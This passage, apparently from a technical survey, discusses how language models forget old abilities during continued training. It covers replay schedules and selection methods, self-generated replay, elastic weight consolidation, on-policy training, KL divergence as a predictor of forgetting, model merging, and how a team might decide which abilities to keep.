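Even if every class gets the same total amount of replay, some may go without it for a long time. Dai and colleagues call the number of steps between two appearances of a class its *rehearsal gap*. Suppose the store holds 200 classes and each step replays examples from 8 of them, chosen at random. Each class then has a 4% chance of appearing at each step, so its average gap is 25 steps. But the chance that a gap exceeds 100 steps is 0.96¹⁰⁰, or about 1.7%. In a simulation of 3,000 steps, the longest gap was 263 steps.

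Dai and colleagues limit the gap between appearances of the same class by shuffling the classes and drawing 8 at each step without replacement. After 25 steps, every class has been drawn and the program reshuffles. The longest possible gap is 49 steps, which occurs when a class appears in the first step of one pass and the last step of the next. The average gap stays at 25 steps.

With ordinary reservoir storage, the shuffled deck raised final accuracy by 0.72 to 1.67 points over independent random draws that were also balanced between classes. When each step replayed 32 examples, long gaps were already rare, and the deck did not clearly help a pretrained model. In one test with equally common classes, it lowered that model's accuracy by 1.1 points. When each step replayed 8 examples and some classes were more common than others, it raised that model's accuracy by 1.5 to 3.5 points. The deck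 adds almost no overhead, but it can't replay a class that has no examples left in the store.

Another option is to replay old data often at the start of training and then at growing intervals, making it a smaller share of the data over time, as Lu, He and colleagues (2026) do in *MSSR*. They based this schedule on the human forgetting curve, which is steep at first and then flattens. On a sequence of three tasks, the schedule alone raised average scores by 0.2 to 1.5 points over replay at regular intervals, depending on the model. When they also chose examples by their estimated risk of being forgotten, the gain was larger but still modest, at 1.4 to 1.7 points.

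In *FOREVER*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that training steps are a poor measure of time, because a step with a high learning rate changes a model more than a step with a low one. They measure how far the weights move during the first 24 steps of a task and call that distance one "day". They then replay stored examples after 1, 2, 4, 7, 15 and 30 such days. If the learning rate later halves, a day lasts roughly twice as many steps.

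With a store of 2% of the earlier data, a 0.6-billion-parameter model trained with *FOREVER* averaged 42.1% on 15 instruction tasks, compared with 34.7% for replay at fixed intervals. However, *FOREVER* also penalizes weight changes during replay, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing. The closest competing method, which also spaces replay according to the forgetting curve but counts ordinary training steps, scored 41.3%.

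### Letting old and new examples compete

All of these methods fix the replay share or its schedule before training starts. Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, let the share depend on what the model is learning and forgetting. They start with two reference models, the original one and a specialist that they train only on the new data. The program then calculates one of two scores for each candidate:

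new example: current model's loss − specialist's loss

old example: current model's loss − original model's loss

The score estimates how much the model could still learn from a new example, or measures how much the model has forgotten for an old one. For each batch, the program draws twice as many candidates as it needs, split equally between old and new examples, and trains on the highest-scoring half.

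Suppose a batch has two places and there are four candidates:

| Candidate | Current loss | Reference loss | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New, A | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| New, B | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Old, C | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Old, D | 2.6 | 2.6 | 0 |

The program trains on A and C. Candidate D has the highest loss, but the original model's loss on D was just as high, so later training has not made the model worse on it.

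At the start of training, the current model is identical to the original, so every old example scores zero and new examples fill nearly all of each batch. As the model learns the new data, the scores of new examples fall and those of forgotten examples rise. By the end of training, old examples made up between 19% and 32% of each batch. Replay therefore increases during training, whereas in *MSSR* it is heaviest at the start. Thede and colleagues did not compare the two schedules, and each may suit its own setting, since *MSSR* trains adapters on short tasks instead of continuing pretraining on billions of tokens.

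Their main comparison used Nemotron, a 12-billion-parameter model from Nvidia whose original training data are available for replay. They trained it on about 12 billion tokens per run, counting both legal text and replayed data, except in one run that was twice as long. They measured forgetting by the rise in loss on held-out general text and by the average drop in accuracy across four groups of tasks: knowledge, reasoning, common sense and languages. In both measures, a gain in one area cannot cancel a loss in another.

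| Method | Replay share | Loss on legal text | Rise in general loss | Drop on tasks, points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No replay | 0% | 0.972 | 0.553 | 12.2 |
| Fixed share | 10% | 0.967 | 0.125 | 6.7 |
| Fixed share | 20% | 0.970 | 0.082 | 5.5 |
| Fixed share | 50% | 0.992 | 0.024 | 3.6 |
| Fixed share, twice the training | 50% | 0.976 | 0.057 | 4.6 |
| Replay on Demand | 21% on average | 0.967 | 0.071 | 4.9 |

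A 10% share of replay cut the rise in general loss by more than three-quarters without worsening results on the legal text. Larger fixed shares reduced forgetting further, but the 50% share noticeably reduced how much the model learned.

Replay on Demand learned the legal text as well as the model with a fixed 10% share did, while its general loss rose by 0.071 instead of 0.125 and its task scores fell by 4.9 points instead of 6.7. But it also used about twice as much replay. Its advantage was smaller over a fixed share of 20%, with which loss rose by 0.082 and task scores fell by 5.5 points, though it also learned the legal text slightly better. Thede and colleagues ran each method once and warn against reading much into small differences, so most of the apparent gain over the 10% share may come from replaying more.

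The advantage was clearer when the same model was trained on German text. With an average replay share of 24%, Replay on Demand led to about as much forgetting as a fixed share of 32%, but the model learned German better, with a loss of 1.788 instead of 1.813. Replay on Demand also chose the kinds of text the model was most prone to forget up to 2.1 times as often as their share of the old data would predict, and well-retained kinds, such as mathematics textbooks, less often.

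Thede and colleagues also tested the parts of the method separately. With the replay share fixed, choosing only the old examples by score worked about as well as choosing them at random. Also choosing the new examples by score improved learning. Forgetting fell substantially only when old and new examples competed for the same places, even though the average replay share was the same. This suggests that in continued pretraining, the timing of replay matters more than picking the most forgotten examples within a fixed share.

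### What the method requires

Replay on Demand saves a team from testing several replay shares, but it adds computation to the training run. At every step, the model computes its loss on twice as many examples as it trains on. Computing a loss takes roughly a third of the computation of a full training step on the same example, so scoring adds about two-thirds to the computation for training. The specialist also needs about as much training as the main run. A team can compute the losses of both reference models once and store them.

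A team without a specialist therefore needs about two and two-thirds ordinary runs' worth of training in total. That is close to the amount needed to try three fixed shares, and more than the amount needed to train for twice as long with a 50% share. In the legal experiment, that longer training led to slightly less forgetting but slightly worse learning.

Smaller models can do some of this work. A 4-billion-parameter specialist worked as well for a 9-billion-parameter model as a full-sized specialist did. Thede and colleagues also recorded which batches the method chose for a 4-billion-parameter model, then trained a 35-billion-parameter model on the same sequence. The larger model learned as well as it did with a fixed share of 32%. Its general loss rose slightly less, by 0.024 instead of 0.027, but its accuracy on general tasks fell slightly more, by 5.0 points instead of 4.4. The recorded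 sequence couldn't adjust to what the larger model forgot, so this result suggests that models of different sizes forget similar things at similar stages.

The method also needs old data that represent what the model knows. The original training data of the Qwen3.5 models are not public, so Thede and colleagues replayed Nemotron's data instead. When they trained the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on German text, the loss on this substitute data rose by 0.028 with Replay on Demand and by 0.035 with a fixed replay share of 17%. But accuracy on general tasks fell more with Replay on Demand, by 6.1 points compared with 5.2 for the fixed share. The 4-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, with drops of 10.7 and 9.0 points. In the larger model, the difference was greatest in reasoning and mathematics.

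The slope term helps explain this. A model's original training brings it close to a minimum of the loss on its own data, so a later rise in that loss is a fairly direct sign of forgetting. The model has not reached a minimum on another developer's data, so during replay it can lower that loss by learning the substitute text. This offsets the rise from forgetting, and the program may do little to replay an ability that the model is losing. Random replay at a fixed share does not depend on changes in the loss. Both methods still caused much less forgetting than training without replay, which lowered the larger model's task accuracy by 10.8 points. A team with no suitable data has to get its replay examples elsewhere, for instance by having the model generate them, as Marek and colleagues did with their small models.

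## Protecting old abilities when the old data are unavailable

A team without the old data usually still has the old model, and a language model can generate text similar to its training data. In *self-generated replay*, the team freezes a copy of the model before an update, generates samples from it, and uses them in place of stored examples.

### Drawing samples and using them

Marek and colleagues prompt the frozen copy with only a start-of-document marker, then sample one token at a time until the text reaches a fixed length. They use a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so each kind of text appears roughly in proportion to the probability the model assigns it.

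Chat models are harder to sample from because developers usually train them to predict only the assistant's replies, so the models may be unable to write realistic user questions. But Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, given only the opening marker, wrote documents like those in its original training data, including a report of a clinical trial, an essay on Cinderella and a Python program.

Training then minimises L_now + λ · L_replay, and there are two ways to compute L_replay. *Training on sampled tokens* treats each token in a sample as the right answer, as in ordinary training. *Output matching* runs the old and new models on the same text and penalises the KL divergence between their full sets of next-token probabilities.

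If the samples come from the old model, both methods push the weights in the same direction on average, but sampled tokens add noise. Suppose the old and new models both give token A a probability of 70% and token B 30%. Output matching makes no change. With sampled tokens, each A pushes A's score up by an amount proportional to 0.3, and each B pushes it down by an amount proportional to 0.7. These pushes cancel on average, since 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.3 × 0.7, but each step still moves the weights.

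On text from another source, the two methods differ even on average. Ordinary training teaches the model to write like that text, while output matching only requires the new model to predict the text as well or as badly as the old one did.

### Replay without stored data

In the experiment with four tasks on digits, the 2-million-parameter model generated both the problems and the answers, such as 347 + 589 = 0936. By the fourth task, the version generating the addition examples had practised addition only on generated problems since the first task. The model still forgot nothing, although short problems with exact answers are an easy case.

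Marek and colleagues also pretrained a 205-million-parameter model on 30 billion tokens of educational web text and fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. Output matching led to the least forgetting, whether the replayed text was real or self-generated. Training directly on the tokens of the replayed text caused only slightly more forgetting.

Their largest experiment fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Llama's original training data are not public, so they compared two substitutes, text generated by the model itself and the published training data of OLMo 3. They measured forgetting as the fall in average accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge. Output matching almost eliminated forgetting with either substitute. Ordinary training on the OLMo text caused more forgetting than fine-tuning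 on Verilog alone, possibly because the model then had to learn two unfamiliar kinds of text instead of one. For a team that has to borrow another developer's data, this result favors matching outputs on the data over training on it directly.

### What the samples miss

Random samples can miss a rare ability. If one document in 10,000 shows the ability, a set of 10,000 samples has a 37% chance of containing no example of it. The updated model may then produce examples less often, which makes them less likely to appear in the samples for the next update.

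Some behaviour appears only in response to particular prompts, such as refusing a harmful request or calling an available tool. Documents generated from an opening marker will seldom contain such prompts. The three tests in the Verilog experiment would not have detected the loss of such behaviour.

Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, trained four chat models on collections of documents. Fine-tuning on invented news articles lowered scores for following instructions by about 8 to 15 points. Mathematics and programming also got worse, while several tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed. The more a model's earlier chat and reasoning training had improved a skill, the more the new training tended to damage it, with a correlation of about 0.9. The model seemed to be returning to its behaviour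 before that earlier training, so replaying documents like those in its pretraining might do little to prevent the damage.

### Jupiter-N

A more direct approach is to give the old model prompts for the behaviour the team wants to keep. Drayson (2026), in *Jupiter-N Technical Report*, describes how Locai Labs, a British company, did this while adapting Nemotron 3 Super, Nvidia's open 120-billion-parameter model, to Welsh, British customs and command-line work. The old model answered 8,200 chat and instruction prompts, some with written reasoning and some without. Drayson added about 2,000 of the old model's longer reasoning records and 15,000 examples from Nvidia's published post-training data, so the mixture also included stored replay. Together these made up 22% of the training examples but only about 10% of the tokens, because the command-line records were very long.

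| Test | Nemotron | Jupiter-N |
| --- | --- | --- |
| School mathematics | 93.6% | 94.0% |
| Following instructions, without reasoning | 79.9% | 81.0% |
| Harmful tasks completed, without reasoning | 78.6% | 73.4% |
| Command-line tasks | 43.6% | 52.7% |
| General knowledge in Welsh | 56.0% | 61.3% |

The model learned new skills without scoring lower on the old ones in the table. But Drayson did not train a version without replay at this size. The run also made only one pass over the data, with a low-rank adapter and a low learning rate, which may have limited forgetting on their own. The evaluation had no tests in French, German or the other non-English languages that Nemotron officially supports.

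Trials with a 4-billion-parameter model are more informative about replay:

| Version | Following instructions | School mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 88.7% | 85.8% |
| New data, no replay | 86.1% | 81.7% |
| New data and self-generated replay | 88.2% | 81.1% |

The replay prompts covered chat and instruction following. Replay recovered most of the loss in instruction following but none of the loss in mathematics. This suggests that replay mainly protects the abilities that the prompts exercise, but the comparison was not controlled, because Drayson also changed other settings between runs.

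### Penalties on changing the weights

An older approach keeps no examples, real or generated. In 2017 Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind introduced *elastic weight consolidation* (EWC), which records how much each weight matters to the old tasks and penalises changes to the important ones. If w* are the weights after the old training and F_i is the importance of weight i, training on new data minimises

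L_now(w) + (λ/2) · Σ F_i (w_i − w*_i)²

The importance values come from the *Fisher information*, which measures how sensitive the model's output probabilities are to each weight. As *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) explains, the penalty approximates the old objective with a quadratic around its minimum. It stands in for the old-task loss, much as the curvature term did for a single step.

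In the two-weight example, the old weights are (0, 0) and the exact curvatures are 10 and 0.1. With λ = 1, the objective is

½((a − 1)² + (b − 1)²) + ½(10a² + 0.1b²)

Setting the slopes to zero gives 11a = 1 and 1.1b = 1, so the solution is (0.091, 0.909), exactly the same as the joint solution. The calculation used no old data beyond the two curvatures.

If the penalty instead treated both weights as equally important, the solution would lie on the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1) for any λ. The myopic run follows the same path, so the penalty would do no better than stopping that run early. In experiments with real networks, *Fishers for Free* (2025) found that penalties weighted by importance worked significantly better than equal ones, even with rough importance values taken from the optimiser's running record of squared gradients.

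The example works perfectly because the old-task loss is exactly quadratic and the two weights affect it independently. Neither is true in a large network. A full record of how the weights interact would have 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion weights, so EWC normally stores only one number per weight. Suppose two weights each have an importance of 5, and an update raises both by 0.1. The penalty predicts that the old-task loss will rise by 0.05. But the same two importances would be stored whether the loss was ½ · 5(a − b)² or ½ · 5(a + b)², where a and b are the changes in the weights. In the first case the update doesn't raise the loss at all, and in the second it raises it by 0.1.

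The importance values are estimates. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, notes that the original EWC paper does not explain in detail how to compute them. The most common method in continual learning is cruder than an approximation that optimisation researchers advise against. Computing the values usually also requires examples of the old tasks, so a team that has only the model's weights may have to estimate importance from substitute or generated text.

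Even good estimates describe only the area around the old weights, and a long training run may move the weights outside it. *RL's Razor* compared how well different measures of change predicted forgetting in a small image network. Weight change, scaled by Fisher information computed on the old task's inputs, accounted for 58% of the variation in forgetting, while a measure of change in the model's outputs accounted for 96%.

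Penalties also accumulate. *SLE-FNO* (2026) notes that EWC can require a separate set of importance values for every earlier task, and that large penalties make later tasks harder to learn. *NORACL* (2026) shows that, in a simplified model of a fixed-size network, the share of new information EWC can store shrinks as a power of the number of tasks. In the one-weight example, if nine earlier tasks each had a curvature of 1 and a minimum at 0, a tenth task with its minimum at 1 would move the weight only to 0.1.

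Teams also have to search for a good value of λ. For simulated robots, *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) reports that 25 worked best among five values between 12 and 175. Yu and colleagues used this general kind of penalty to protect weights, and it helped only slightly.

### Learning from the model's own answers

How much a model forgets also depends on where the new training examples come from. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models on three tasks: following instructions, answering general-knowledge questions, and reaching a target number by arithmetic (Countdown). They fine-tuned some models on correct answers from a larger Llama model. They trained others with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model samples several answers to each prompt and training favours the better ones.

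The table shows the gain on the new task and the average drop on other tasks, in percentage points. The other tasks included mathematics and two safety tests.

| Model and new task | Gain, outside answers | Drop, outside answers | Gain, GRPO | Drop, GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
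| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Fine-tuning on outside answers taught instruction following better but always caused more forgetting. GRPO often includes a KL penalty for moving away from the original model, but removing the penalty made little difference except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. A simpler reinforcement-learning method also caused little forgetting, though models learned less with it.

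Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to on-policy data, meaning answers from the model in its current state. Collecting the model's own correct answers once, before training, did not prevent forgetting. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model that learned general knowledge from such answers lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 28.9 when it learned from outside answers. When they collected new answers at the start of each pass through the data, two Qwen models forgot little or nothing and learned at least about as much as they did from outside answers. These results are compatible with the success of self-generated replay, which uses a fixed set of samples to represent the old tasks instead of teaching a new one.

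*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves, in a simple case, that training on answers from outside the model can erase old behaviour. Suppose a model gives a share β of its probability to old behaviour and the rest to new behaviour, and the two do not overlap. Its loss on new examples alone is −log(1 − β), which is 0.69 when β is a half and zero only when β is zero. Ordinary training lowers this loss by reducing β, so it eventually removes the old behaviour completely, even though the model could represent both.

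According to *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026), most forgetting comes from tokens where the training data contradict the model's confident prediction. Excluding these tokens from training nearly eliminated forgetting. But if an update is meant to correct a confident mistake, such as an outdated fact, excluding them could leave the mistake in place.

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, which a collection of documents doesn't provide, so Padmanabhan and colleagues use a form of output matching for documents. A frozen copy of the model reads the beginning of a document and predicts the next sentence. The model in training predicts the same sentence without seeing the beginning, and training brings its probabilities closer to the copy's. To match the copy, the model has to store the information from the beginning of the document. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's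 scores by nearly 15 points in instruction following and more than 25 in mathematics. Their method kept both drops below 5 points, and the model learned more from the documents than it did with ordinary fine-tuning.

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to worked examples. The model answers a prompt without help, and a copy of the model that can see a worked example supplies the target probabilities for that answer. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this method produced better results on new tasks and much less forgetting.

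The evidence on a related method, self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), is contradictory. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a better trade-off between learning and forgetting than GRPO. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that SDPO forgot more than GRPO over a series of updates and sometimes collapsed. They attribute this to the teacher and student copies reinforcing each other's quirks. They conclude that the method works when the teacher's targets are stable, so on-policy answers are not enough on their own.

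### Does KL divergence predict forgetting?

*RL's Razor* proposes an explanation for why models forget less when trained with reinforcement learning. Many different outputs can solve a new task, and reinforcement learning tends to find a solution close to what the model already does.

The experimenters tested this with a network that had to classify handwritten digits as even or odd by outputting any digit of the right kind. Suppose that, for an image of a 4, the network assigns a probability of 40% to 4, 10% to each other even digit, and 20% to the odd digits combined. The nearest solution raises the even digits in proportion, to 50% for 4 and 12.5% for each of the others. Its divergence from the old output is log(1/0.8), or 0.22. If the training labels instead required the answer 0 for every even digit, the network would be just as accurate, but the divergence would be log(1/0.1), or 2.30.

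They measured the divergence between the old and new models on the new task's inputs, averaging over the old model's outputs. A curve based on this divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the small network and 71% in a language model with 3 billion parameters. They also fine-tuned the small network on labels chosen to minimize the divergence, and it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. This result is stronger evidence than the correlation alone that the divergence affects forgetting.

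Chen and colleagues found a weaker relation. Across 18 trained models, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so a straight line would account for only about 27% of the variation in forgetting. One Qwen model lost 14.0 points with a divergence of 3.0, while a Llama model lost nothing with a divergence of 70.6.

Part of the disagreement arises because those two models had learned different tasks, and divergences were far higher on Countdown than on the other two tasks. When three training methods are compared within each of the six combinations of model and task, GRPO always has the lowest divergence and the least forgetting. But when only training on outside answers and training on the model's own earlier answers are compared, the method with the higher divergence caused more forgetting in just two of the six combinations, both of which involved learning to follow instructions.

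*TMS* (2026) shows that a model's divergence on an old task limits how much its performance on that task can change. The task's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, can change by at most the average of √(2 · KL) over the task's own prompts, where KL is the divergence on each prompt. A divergence of 0.02 on every prompt limits the change to 0.2, and a divergence of 0.5 or more sets no limit. *RL's Razor* measures divergence on the new task, which gives no such guarantee for the old ones.

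This may also explain why output matching worked for Marek and colleagues, while Padmanabhan and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty to fine-tuning barely reduced forgetting. Marek and colleagues applied the penalty to text that resembled the old data. A penalty that covers only the new documents lets the model's behaviour change on other text. On released model updates, Sheng and Lu found no signal, including KL, that predicted broken answers across all tasks. A small divergence on the new task is therefore encouraging, but a team still has to test the old tasks.

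### Lookahead updates

If training on the new data starts at a minimum of the old-task loss, the old-task gradient is zero there, so replay and penalties begin to correct the model only after it has moved away. A lookahead method takes a trial step, computes the gradients at that point, and uses them to choose the real step.

In the two-weight example, a trial step on the new data reaches (0.1, 0.1), where the old and new gradients add up to (0.1, −0.89). Using this combined gradient to take a step from the starting point moves the weights to (−0.01, 0.089). The old-task loss rises to only 0.0009, compared with 0.0505 after the ordinary first step, but the new loss also falls less, to 0.925 instead of 0.81.

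*Beyond Myopic Alignment* develops a more elaborate version for image classifiers. At each step, the program tries several mixtures of the new gradient and the gradient from stored images, then chooses an update that also does well under the worst of these mixtures. The table shows final accuracy with 1,000 stored images for the two CIFAR datasets and 2,000 for TinyImageNet.

| Image set | Ordinary replay | Lookahead | Best other method listed |
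| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 42.0% | 71.5% | 58.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 11.9% | 18.2% | 19.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 10.5% | 12.8% | 14.2% |

The gain was large on the ten-class dataset, but another method had higher final accuracy on the two harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, raising the number of trial directions from 2 to 5 increased accuracy by 0.7 points and training time by about 13%. Going from 5 to 10 added only 0.1 points and increased training time by another 32%. The method still needs stored examples. A language model's own samples might replace them, but these experiments did not test that.

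### Merging the old and new models

Model merging needs neither old data nor further training. In its simplest form, a team averages the weights of the two versions:

merged weights = α · old weights + (1 − α) · new weights

In the two-weight example, every such average lies on the diagonal between (0, 0) and (1, 1), so merging is no better than stopping early. Real training does not follow a straight line, and an average may do better or worse than either version.

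Harmon and colleagues merged three 7-billion-parameter models with the versions they came from. For Qwen2.5-Coder and OpenThinker3, even a small share of the old weights lowered performance, severely for OpenThinker3. Merging slightly improved OpenThinker overall, but it still turned a moderate number of correct answers into wrong ones.

Earlier studies reported better results from averaging models. Harmon and colleagues cite work in which it reduced the loss of abilities caused by training on human preferences, and a large study in which simple averaging worked well for continual learning. They suggest two reasons for the difference. They merged only two versions at a time, whereas earlier work often merged eight or more, and the weights of their versions had probably moved further apart.

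## What preservation costs, and when an old ability should be dropped

Replay, regression tests and penalties on change all help preserve old behaviour, even if it is unsafe or outdated, or was wrong from the start. Yi and colleagues had to retire some regression tests because faulty records were blocking correct fixes. Similarly, if a team had used the flattering version of GPT-4o from April 2025 to generate samples for self-generated replay, it would have trained the next version to flatter users.

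Some knowledge also goes out of date. *Continual Learning in Transition* describes a line of research that updates outdated facts while retaining those that do not change. *Lifelong Pretraining* (2021) trained language models on research papers and on tweets, but tested retention only on the research papers, citing little practical need for a model that does well on old tweets.

How much it helps to replay old data during training depends on the subject. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) trained 3-billion-parameter language models on 114 monthly collections of web pages, from May 2013 to July 2024. Without replay, the models forgot much of the older web text. Replay also helped on mathematics questions and on the documentation of NumPy, a fairly stable programming library. But it made the models worse on Stack Overflow, a programming forum, and on the documentation of PyTorch,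 a library that changes quickly. A single replay policy is therefore unlikely to suit every subject.

### Do agents revise outdated rules?

*Beyond Endpoint Performance* tests this with agents that trade in a simulated market. The model stays fixed, and the agent learns by rewriting its memory or skills after each episode. The benchmark includes 600 sequences in which the first three episodes follow one market relation and the last two follow the opposite one. A rule that made money in the first three episodes should lose money in the last two.

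The experimenters saved the agent's memory after the third, fourth and fifth episodes and tested each copy on the same unseen task, which followed the new relation. The score combined the account's return with penalties for breaking risk limits. They compared nine methods with a baseline agent that kept nothing between episodes.

No method adapted reliably, and none of the gains over the baseline was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The largest average gain, 0.72 points after two updates, came from a memory in which a single experience can replace a rule. It started 0.63 points below the baseline and finished only 0.09 above it, so most of the gain was recovery from a poor start. In sequences where the relation never changed, this method scored 0.46 points below the baseline on similar new tasks, perhaps because single experiences are often misleading.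 Another method, SkillBoost, rose from 0.28 points below the baseline to 0.38 above it after one update, then fell back to the baseline after the second.

Some of this slowness may be reasonable, since two episodes are little evidence for abandoning a rule. The results also come from one kind of simulated task. But one case shows how a regression limit can block a needed revision. SkillBoost proposed new instructions for the agent and tested them on four tasks, three from before the relation changed and one from after. The table gives the change in score compared with having no saved instructions.

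| Candidate | Three earlier tasks, average | New task | All four, average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | −0.68 | +3.38 | +0.34 |
| B | −2.94 | +12.14 | +0.83 |
| C | +5.29 | −8.92 | +1.74 |

SkillBoost accepts a candidate only if fewer than 25% of the tasks get worse. With four tasks, one is 25%, so the limit allowed no losses. Candidates A and B each did worse on one earlier task and C did worse on the new task, so SkillBoost rejected all three. Without the limit, it would have chosen C, which had the best average but was the worst under current conditions. If it had used only the two most recent tasks, it would have chosen B.

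Judging a candidate only on recent tasks is not safe either, because ordinary forgetting would also go undetected. The team needs to know which tests depend on the old relation so it can retire those and judge the candidate on the rest.

In the study's comparison of rules for accepting updates, limits of this kind cut the share of harmful updates from 12.4% to 6.2%. But they also raised the share of decisions that passed over a better candidate from zero to 16.5%. The limits made updating safer mainly by letting fewer updates through, since the agent's own tests still agreed with results on unseen tasks only about 56% of the time.

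### When past experience becomes a burden

Even correct old knowledge can slow a model down. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (Lanzillota, Samiei and colleagues, 2026) analyses this using *average lifelong error*, a measure that Kumar and colleagues proposed. It is the model's error on whatever data come next, averaged over the model's whole life, so a task counts only while it is the current one.

They compare two learners that make the same number of updates with the same batch size. The *joint learner* keeps its weights and trains on a mixture of all the data so far. The *fresh learner* resets its weights at the start of each task and trains only on that task's data. A task here is a period in which the kind of data stays the same.

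Let N be the number of training steps in each task. Let D_fresh and D_joint be the total extra error that each learner makes before its performance settles. Let I, the *instability*, be how much higher the joint learner's error is than the fresh learner's once both have settled. The benefit of keeping the past is then

ALE_fresh − ALE_joint = (D_fresh − D_joint)/N − I

The first term is the head start from past experience. It shrinks as the task goes on, because it is spread over more steps. The second is the lasting cost of fitting old and new data at once. If I is positive, the two cancel at the *critical task duration*:

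N* = (D_fresh − D_joint)/I

Suppose the fresh learner makes 120 units of extra error while it learns, the joint learner makes 20, and I is 0.02. The critical duration, N*, is then 100/0.02, or 5,000 steps. Joint learning lowers the average error by 0.08 in a task of 1,000 steps, but raises it by 0.015 in a task of 20,000 steps. N* is therefore how long present conditions must last before starting afresh would have been better, not the age at which a memory expires. If I is zero or negative, then under the theory there is no such point.

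The experiments broadly fit the theory. The table shows average accuracy or success over the learner's life.

| Tasks | Steps per task | Fresh learner | Joint learner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same ten image classes, changing from 2004 to 2014 | 3,000 | 46.5% | 68.1% |
| The same ten image classes, changing from 2004 to 2014 | 12,000 | 64.1% | 73.2% |
| Five unrelated image sets | 3,000 | 47.0% | 43.0% |
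| Ten simulated robot tasks | 500 | 51.4% | 27.4% |

Earlier learning still helped when the images changed slowly, although it helped less as the tasks got longer. It hurt performance when the tasks were unrelated. The robot results varied widely.

Few teams would reset a language model's weights before an update, so the realistic alternative to replay is to keep the weights and train only on new data. Lanzillota and colleagues did not include this approach in their benchmark experiments. In their theory, this learner has the same instability as the fresh one but a different learning cost. If the old weights are a better starting point than random ones, it learns faster, D_fresh falls, and replay becomes a burden sooner.

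A team can also keep data from only its more recent tasks. In one calculation for a simulated world that drifts at random, the best number of recent tasks to train on was 173 when each task lasted one step, 17 at 10 steps, 2 at 100 steps and 1 at 1,000. If the world stays within fixed bounds, it is best to train on all past tasks, and if it moves steadily in one direction, it is best to train on only the current task.

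None of this shows that users can do without an old ability. The measure gives no weight to a request that has not come back, however serious a failure would be when it does. Lanzillota and colleagues make the same reservation. They stress that they have proved only that full retention is not always best, not that it is harmful.

### More storage, less new learning

Computation costs far more than storage, so keeping all the old data may not spare a team from choosing which abilities to drop. *Forget Forgetting* (Cho, Moon and colleagues, 2025) cites prices of over $30 an hour for a machine with eight A100 processors and under $25 a month for a terabyte of storage.

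Researchers trained an image classifier on 100 classes in ten groups of ten, replaying images from earlier groups. With 20 stored images per class, average accuracy was 48.6%. It rose to 71.6% with 200 images per class and 75.7% with 400 (80% of the original data). But as the number of stored images grew, accuracy on new classes generally fell and training took longer.

This happens because their program trains on all the new and stored images together. The tenth group has 5,000 new images. With 20 stored images for each of the 90 earlier classes, the store adds 1,800, and new images make up 74% of the training data. With 400 per class, the store adds 36,000, the new images' share falls to 12%, and each pass through the data takes about six times as much computation. A team can avoid both effects by keeping the share of stored images in training constant, because a larger store then adds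 variety without reducing the share of new images.

Cho and colleagues propose a different remedy. Early in each new task, they move the 80% of weights that seem least useful halfway back to their earlier values, to make the model more adaptable. They then average the weights over the rest of training. With 400 stored images per class, accuracy rose from 75.7% to 77.7%. Most of the benefit came from the averaging. Leaving out the reset lowered accuracy by 1.8 points with 20 images per class and by only 0.5 with 400, although one would expect the reset to matter more when a large store is holding back new learning.

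### Choosing what to protect

Since protection costs computation and can preserve mistakes, a team has to choose. One workable procedure has four steps:

1. List the abilities that users rely on, and count how often the current data exercise each one.
2. Estimate what it would cost to lose each ability.
3. Mark each one to keep, change or remove.
4. Give every change or removal an owner, a reason and a date.

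For the second step, a rough estimate is enough:

cost of a loss = uses per month × harm per failure × months until someone notices

Rare abilities need particular attention because the current data do little to maintain them and their loss can go unnoticed for a long time.

Take an invented payroll assistant that handles about 10,000 requests a month in 2026. Four of its abilities are in the table.

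| Ability | Uses per month | Harm per failure | Time until noticed | Cost of a complete loss | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explaining a payslip | 8,000 | $1 | 1 day | $270 | Keep |
| Calculating court-ordered deductions | 10 | $2,000 | 3 months | $60,000 | Keep, with strong protection |
| Applying 2025 tax rates | 50 | $100 | 1 month | $5,000 | Limit to 2025 pay |
| Exporting files to a discontinued accounting program | 2 | $20 | 3 months | $120 | Remove |

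Payslip explanations are by far the most common task, but an ordinary set of tests is enough to protect them. Every update trains on them, and users would complain within a day if the explanations got worse.

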